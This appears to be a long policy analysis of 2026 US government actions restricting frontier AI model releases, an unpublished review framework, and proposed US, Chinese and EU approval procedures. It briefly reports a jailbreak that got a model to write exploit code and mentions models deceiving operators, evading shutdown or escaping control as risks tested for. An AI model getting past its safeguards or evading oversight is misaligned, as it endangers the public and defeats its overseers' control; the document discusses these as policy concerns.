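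The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

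#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government's concern went beyond one jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks. DW reported that officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the flaws that such models find. Agencies had until 2 July to carry out the executive order's first instructions on cyber defence, so much of that work was probably still under way.

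Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing new. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models over minor ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

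Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are correct, they rebut the complaint about Amazon's jailbreak, but they do not fully rebut the official's wider argument that somebody might find a worse jailbreak before the government was ready. However, that argument would justify delaying any model of similar ability, and a delay would have been much less disruptive before the release than three days after it.

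#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented.

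Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

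The law firm Mayer Brown thought the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but found the use of these powers novel in several respects. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also told companies that using software over the internet does not count as an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's drafters thought the department lacked that power. The letter also required a licence worldwide, although the regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries.

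The letter set no end date. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, but obeyed it and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority under the statute.

#### How access came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

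Anthropic meanwhile trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the department had to take Fable 5 away from everyone.

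The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The same day, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for their research. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, and it is not clear whether the department asked for any of them in return for lifting the controls.

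The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, from 12 June until Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some accounts give 18 days, which is the length of the export controls, in force from 12 June to 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The organisations named in the second letter could return to Mythos 5 after about two weeks.

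The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

### The limited rollout of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already discussing its next model with the administration before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure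 that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was now normal for models of that calibre. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the largest version of the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", a danger level in its safety rules.

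*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. The administration approved customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release. But it said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

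CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that the government had given any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was under an order that made it unlawful to give foreigners access to Fable 5 without a licence. OpenAI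 had received a request, and no known order prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June as planned.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework required by the June order "was complete by the deadline", but the White House would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials explained the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

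Under the order, the test of cyber ability is classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House decided to share its details only with companies that take part. According to The Next Web, an official said that the White House would not "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to cheat, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. The reason for withholding the deadlines, the reviewers' names or the definition of a covered model is less clear.

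The known details of the framework come from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer can't tell from the definition alone whether its model is covered. The earlier order relied on a test of cyber ability and did not mention closed source.

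Companies can submit a model for a review of up to 30 days. Nolan reports that officials want to receive models as close to launch as possible, and that people from several parts of the administration carry out the review rather than a single agency. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan took this to mean the company's own employees. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month.

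The framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. It also states that it does not restrict open models that have already been released. A voluntary American process could do little about the strongest Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

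American developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Being spared a review could help them catch up with the leading companies, but some developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that secrecy helps the largest companies because they are the ones that have read the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, though the administration said it was talking to many more companies.

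A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, called it the rulebook for keeping technology companies from endangering the public, and said it could not work if only those companies knew what was in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thought a civilian agency should do the work, where people could see and question it. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) examined it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*.

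### The dispute over whether this is licensing

Adam Conner makes the fullest argument that the federal reviews are a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together amount to one. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. He regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that comes after. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", as quoted by Nolan. The White House says companies take part by choice.

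For 18 days in June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to licensing in the ordinary sense. The Commerce Department had made it unlawful to give foreigners access without its permission, and Anthropic could not serve anyone else without breaking that rule. But the requirement began only after the models' release and applied to one company, so it was closer to an emergency suspension than to prior approval. The government published no official finding to accompany it.

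GPT-5.6 is the harder case. No law required OpenAI to wait, but how free it was to refuse depended on how it expected officials to respond. The only evidence of how they might respond is Anthropic's case. By the official's account, Anthropic declined to pause its release, and it received the directive three days after the launch. A company in OpenAI's position could reasonably conclude that the same might happen to it.

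The example is difficult to interpret because the administration was already fighting with Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled it out. Transformer's article said it was hard to tell whether safety concerns or dislike of the company had motivated the directive. Officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which they had no comparable dispute, and this is some evidence that the motive was safety. Hostility may still have made the treatment of Anthropic harsher, since it received an order after its launch while OpenAI received a request before launching. But that difference could also reflect OpenAI's agreement to wait.

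The one advantage of the informal reviews was their speed. Officials lifted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks and those on Fable 5 in less than three. But neither company had a deadline to hold officials to, a published standard to meet or a formal appeal to an independent body, all of which a licensing statute could provide.

Conner gives an example of how officials could abuse such a process. Before an election, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He does not claim this has happened. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

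Critics of the process mostly want to replace it with clearer rules. Anthropic repeated on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that would not need a new law: the Commerce Department could publish an export control that specifies the technical features of the models it is worried about, so that every developer would know the threshold. Conner wants Congress to act, and thinks it may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

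## The steps of an approval procedure in China and in the bills before Congress

Critics of the federal reviews want Congress to replace them with a written procedure. It would have to specify what a developer submits, who tests the model, how long testing can take and who decides. It would also need rules for updated models, appeals and penalties. China already has such a procedure for public AI services. Several American bills contain parts of one, though few would make a developer wait for government approval.

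### China's review of public AI services

Since 15 August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in China has generally had to go through a state review. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require this for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials have read that to include most public chatbots. The company carries out a security assessment and files the results and details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Formally, this is only a filing, but companies treat it as permission. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it.

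Technical rules from February 2024 set the pass marks. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. A national standard replaced these rules in November 2025.

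Officials also test the models by asking them questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first review for reasons it found unclear, and that the whole process took months. The filing rules for algorithms give the regulator 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for the security assessment. The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. A service that only connects to a model already on the list can use a lighter local registration.

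If the details in a company's algorithm filing change, the company has ten working days to update it. If the company breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order it to correct the problem or, in serious cases, suspend the service. The Measures don't cover internal use, because they exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China.

These numbers show that a regulator can get through hundreds of filings. They are much weaker evidence that a review can catch a model with dangerous abilities, because most of the tests check the content of a model's answers. Writing a list of forbidden answers is far easier than testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

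### Which American designs require approval

The table compares five American designs. Four are bills in Congress and the fifth is Anthropic's draft.

| Step | Hawley–Blumenthal (S.2938) | Warner (S.5061) | Sanders–Casar | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of control | Access, as a condition of release | Access | Prior approval, with a ban and a pause | Emergency suspension | Emergency suspension |
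| What the developer provides | Whatever the Energy Department requests, including code, training data and weights | Weights and the software needed to run the model | Whatever the new department's review requires | Nothing in advance under this section | Safety plans, model reports and access for outside evaluators |
| Time limit | None for testing | Access at least 21 days before release | Pause until the new department has rules | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | Depends on the court |
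| Who can stop the model | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Nobody, if the developer gives access | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Reaches internal use? | Testing does; the ban on release does not | Probably not | Yes, through the pause on development | Yes | Apparently, since it covers "use" |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | Fines tied to worldwide revenue, in its June proposal |

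Only the Sanders–Casar bill would make approval the general rule for advanced models. It would require advanced systems to get federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The American AI Security Act, which has an exception for missed deadlines, is the next closest to such a rule.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced system without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme and handing over the materials that the department requests. This resembles an approval requirement, but the system would not have to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release its model immediately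 after receiving an alarming report on it.

*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, argues that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, makes the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" anyway, and that it would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill gives that prediction some support, because it would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on licensing and certification. The Secretary would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". But Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of this, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

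Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is more plainly an access rule. Warner introduced it on 21 July, and the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) described it as establishing "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to these models for testing. The NSA would then send the developer security guidance that the bill calls voluntary, so the developer could still decide whether to release the model. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, contrasts this required access with the voluntary arrangement in President Trump's June order.

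### What the developer submits and who tests it

Under S.2938, the Energy Department could request a system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its design and training. A thief who obtained all of these could run the model and learn much about how to build the next one. The bill sets no specific security standard for the department's copies.

The department would then run classified tests to estimate how likely the system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testers would have to use jailbreaking techniques at least as good as those the model would face in real use. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. This kind of testing suits some of the listed incidents, such as attempts to deceive the system's operators or avoid a shutdown. But the list also includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties,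 economic competition and healthy labour markets, and no laboratory test could measure a model's effect on employment.

Under Warner's bill, the developer would submit less. It would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center the weights and the files needed to run the model, but not the training data. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could use a secure test-bed to see how an unreleased model affected their own systems. This addresses the complaint that the 2026 reviews, by holding models back, also kept them from defenders. Three weeks gives a power company little time to find and repair many flaws, but it is better than learning about them on the day of release.

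A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would decide which abilities make a model dangerous enough for the bill to cover. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside it, including experts who work with AI developers. Members could not vote on matters that directly benefit their employers. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, but the bill does not delay developers' duty to give access. As written, it might require developers to comply before the board had explained which models are covered.

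Neither bill has a pass mark like China's. Warner's doesn't need one, because the NSA only gives advice. The omission matters more in S.2938, because the department would produce a formal report on risks without any rule for acting on it. Congress could set a pass mark later, after learning from the tests what would be reasonable, and the bill's stated purpose is to collect that kind of evidence. Until then, the public would depend on the developer's judgement and any informal pressure from officials.

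### Deadlines and what happens when officials are slow

Under Warner's bill, a developer planning to release a model on 1 April 2027 would have to give the NSA access by 11 March. It could then release the model on 1 April even if the agency had barely begun testing. The developer would therefore know in advance how long the review could delay release, but a slow review would leave the public exposed to risks the agency had not yet tested for.

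S.2938 has no such date. A developer that had supplied everything the Energy Department asked for could argue that it was complying and free to release its model. But the department could keep asking for more, and releasing the model would be unlawful until the developer answered. Officials could therefore hold a model back for months without refusing it or giving a reason. A staff shortage might unintentionally cause the same delay, since the bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

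Delays in setting up the regulator would hurt developers most under the Sanders–Casar bill. Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that advanced development would stop until the new regulator was running and had established clear rules and review processes. If the regulator took three years to write its rules, the pause would last three years. The sponsors see this as an advantage, because companies would want the regulator to start work quickly. Opponents could object that a future president who disliked AI, or neglected the regulator, could extend the pause without a vote in Congress.

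### A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would allow release by default. Crowell & Moring says the bill was introduced in June 2026, but the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July. A large developer would have to file a yearly statement with the Commerce Department identifying its owners and offices, pay a fee, and publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. It could not develop or operate a frontier model without that statement on file, but the department could not reject a model on the basis of the statement.

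Section 8 of the bill lets the Commerce Secretary intervene. Suppose the developer releases its model on 1 April and the Secretary concludes a few days later that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a weapon or a model evading control. Before intervening, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing.

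If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 10 April, it takes effect that day. The developer has until 20 April to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the developer gets to see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for it. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 25 May, or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. A developer that requested a hearing on 11 April and got a decision on 11 May would be free of the order on 18 May unless a final order replaced it.

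A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If the Secretary has not decided by the 45th day, the provisional order lapses. The bill allows a second provisional order on the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

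The Secretary's order could shut down the whole model, restrict particular users, purposes or ways of reaching it, or allow access only with specified safeguards. The order must state what would end it and, if a fix is possible, describe the fix. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

If the government had used section 8 for the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, its order, unlike Lutnick's letter, would have had to describe the danger and expire by a set date, and Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing. But the bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The export controls lasted only 18 days, so they would have ended before a judge could hear any other challenge from Anthropic.

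The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that broke this rule, which covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. The rule might cover an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, though a company that has agreed to wait is unlikely to sue. A larger gap is that the rule applies only to restrictions imposed "on the ground that" a model poses such a risk. The June letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. The Commerce Department could argue that this is a different ground, and that export controls remain available for it. Courts would have to decide whether such a reason was genuine, which they are often reluctant to do in national security cases.

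### Whether an agency or a court should decide

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft describe a similar catastrophe. According to Baker Botts, the draft also sets the threshold at more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it limits the cause to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. They differ most in who decides first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary stops the model and a court may review the final order later, while Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before the model is stopped.

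This affects how closely the judge examines the decision. When reviewing a final order under section 8, the federal district court in Washington could overturn it only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", so a judge who would have let the model stay online would still have to uphold a well-reasoned order to remove it. If the judge is instead hearing the government's request for the first time, there is no earlier decision to defer to.

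Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day when someone shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which weakens the usual argument for letting an agency act first, that courts are too slow. A better argument is expertise. The Commerce Department has people who test models, while a judge would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's, perhaps on classified evidence. A judge who found both sides plausible would probably leave the model online, because the department would have the burden of proof.

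The best reason to prefer a court is the risk of political abuse. Under section 8, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the new oversight system, but does not need that official's agreement. A president could press a Cabinet member to act against a company he disliked much more easily than he could press a judge with life tenure. The administration's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 makes this a practical concern. However, Anthropic would be one of the defendants under its own draft and has an obvious interest in making the government's job difficult. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, however strong the agency's evidence.

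Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading developers caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The first case would therefore have no close precedent. The absence of such incidents does not show that the threshold is too high, because the court would be judging a foreseeable risk rather than harm that had already happened.

Congress could compromise by combining Warner's access rule with Anthropic's court rule. American merger law already works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who object generally have to ask a court to block the deal. Under the combined rule, officials would see an AI model before release, and the release would go ahead unless a judge stopped it. The government would still have to prove its case, but it could start preparing before the model was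 public.

### Updated models and internal use

Developers change their models constantly, so a rule that covered only the exact version officials had examined would be easy to avoid. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order suspending a model would also apply to any version made by changing the model's weights, for example by further training or by merging it with another model, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. It would also apply to new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, to stop the developer from releasing a copy under another name. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who bought the business, but not an unrelated company that had trained its own model on the outputs.

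Warner's testing rules don't define a new model. If every small update counted as one, developers would have to wait 21 days to fix bugs, including security flaws. But a developer could submit a weak version and add the dangerous abilities later if no updates counted. S.2938 treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, but doesn't define "substantially".

The bills also differ over models that never leave the company. S.2938 defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on release would not stop internal use, but its testing duties would apply once a company took steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could demand the weights of a model the company had no plans to sell and test it, but could not tell the company to stop using it. Warner's 21 days count back from the model's introduction into "interstate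 or foreign commerce". That probably includes a limited release to business partners, like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, but probably not use by the company's own staff.

Officials need to know about internal use to exercise a power over it. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures. If that body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Anthropic's draft gives outside evaluators the same deadline. Under both proposals, the government's ability to act in time would depend heavily on private assessors finding the problem first.

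### Penalties

The minimum daily fines in the two access bills are small compared with the developers' budgets. The $1 million minimum in S.2938 is 0.7% of the $142 million a day that Anthropic has reportedly committed to computing, and the $100,000 minimum in Warner's bill is 0.07%. Neither bill sets a maximum, so a court could impose much more, but a company deciding whether to comply could not easily predict the amount. S.2938 does penalize a refusal to hand over materials as well as an unlawful release, so a developer could not avoid the fine by keeping its model private.

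Before a developer could be fined under Warner's bill for releasing a model without giving the NSA access, the Attorney General would have to warn it and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give that access. A developer could therefore release early, wait for the warning and comply within the week without paying anything. Withdrawing the model would also not undo the release of any weights the developer had already published.

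Second, the fine would run for each day that the model was available without the NSA's security guidance, but it would apply only to someone who had broken the access rule. A developer that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if the guidance never arrived. A developer that gave access late and kept its model on sale could be fined until the guidance arrived, and the NSA has no deadline for sending it.

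The suspension bill has heavier penalties. Anyone who violated an emergency order under section 8 could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The Sanders–Casar bill has a maximum sentence of 20 years. The threat of prison gives executives a personal reason to comply, since shareholders can bear the cost of a fine.

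### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union lets developers release models without the European Commission's approval and acts afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model in the highest risk category must notify the Commission, assess the model itself and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

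If the Commission has concerns, it can request documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through its programming interface or source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the rules or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found. As its strongest measure, it can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requesting any of these measures, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer and, if the developer offers suitable commitments, make them binding.

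The Commission can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 days of the minimum fine in S.2938. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. As in the FRONTIER Act, an agency acts first and judges review its decision, but the Commission does not have to find that a catastrophe is imminent, and it has no 45-day limit. Its powers do not cover most purely internal use, because the rules apply to models on the European market.

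### The bills after the November election

None of these American proposals had become law by early December 2026. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 as the latest action. The bills lapse in January, and although their sponsors can reintroduce them, the legislative process will start over.

For a time in September, a different Senate bill looked more likely to move. Senators from both parties might introduce it the following week, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Almost at once, they disagreed over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, lent some support, saying of frontier models on 14 September, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026,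 *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). By the end of the month, talks between Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could take up a bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress. Because no text has been introduced, it is impossible to tell whether the senators would have required approval or something weaker.

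After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. By Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster in the Senate. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so an approval law would probably need either his consent or a good deal of Republican support.

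The sponsors are also still changing their bills. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act's power could be used earlier, since it does not require an incident. The same firm describes another Warner proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. Sanders also seeks approval indirectly, through a bill that Gizmodo reports would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed several laws, including one requiring government approval of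 AI systems before release.

As of 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which of the main ideas would go into a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones. Three of the bills already have sponsors from both parties: the American AI Security Act, the FRONTIER Act and S.2938.

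## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Two approval laws could use the same test and get the same results, yet one might allow every model to be released and the other none, because they set different burdens of proof. The burden of proof covers several separate choices. Lawmakers must decide who supplies the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. They must set the standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Lawmakers also need a default on silence, a rule for what happens to an application when the authority misses its deadline.

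Under S.2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer supplies the evidence, but nobody loses if it is inconclusive. Reason (2025) described the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment", but the bill sets no pass mark. MIRI, which supports the bill, values it partly for the "situational awareness" it would give the government (*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, 2025). That is a fairer description of the bill than Reason's.

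### One test under two rules

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. The authority's test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so it flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. The other 865 models pass, and 855 of them are safe, so a model that passes is about 98.8% likely to be safe.

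If the government can block a model only by showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can't block any, because even a flagged model is probably safe. All 1,000 models are released, including the 40 dangerous ones that the test caught. If the developer must instead show that its model is 99% likely to be safe, even a model that passes the test falls short, so all 1,000 are blocked, including the 950 safe ones. Under both rules, the test result has no effect on which models are released.

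A standard between these two would make the test useful. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm, on average, as blocking a safe one. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile when 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). The authority would then block the 135 flagged models, including 95 safe ones, and release the rest, including 10 dangerous ones. The more-likely-than-not standard makes sense when the two mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly are when two companies sue each other over money.

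These results depend heavily on how many models are dangerous to begin with, which nobody knows.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a passing model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 94.7% |

If 1% of frontier models are unsafe, a model is 99% likely to be safe before anyone tests it. If 20% are unsafe, the government can win with a single flagged result. So two officials who agree about the test and the legal standard could still disagree about the same model because they started with different beliefs about how many frontier models are unsafe.

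In the 5% case, a second test with the same error rates would help both sides. A model that both tests flagged would be about 77% likely to be dangerous, and one that passed both would be about 99.7% likely to be safe. But these figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and a model that hides an ability from one test might well hide it from a similar one.

### How existing and proposed rules divide the burden

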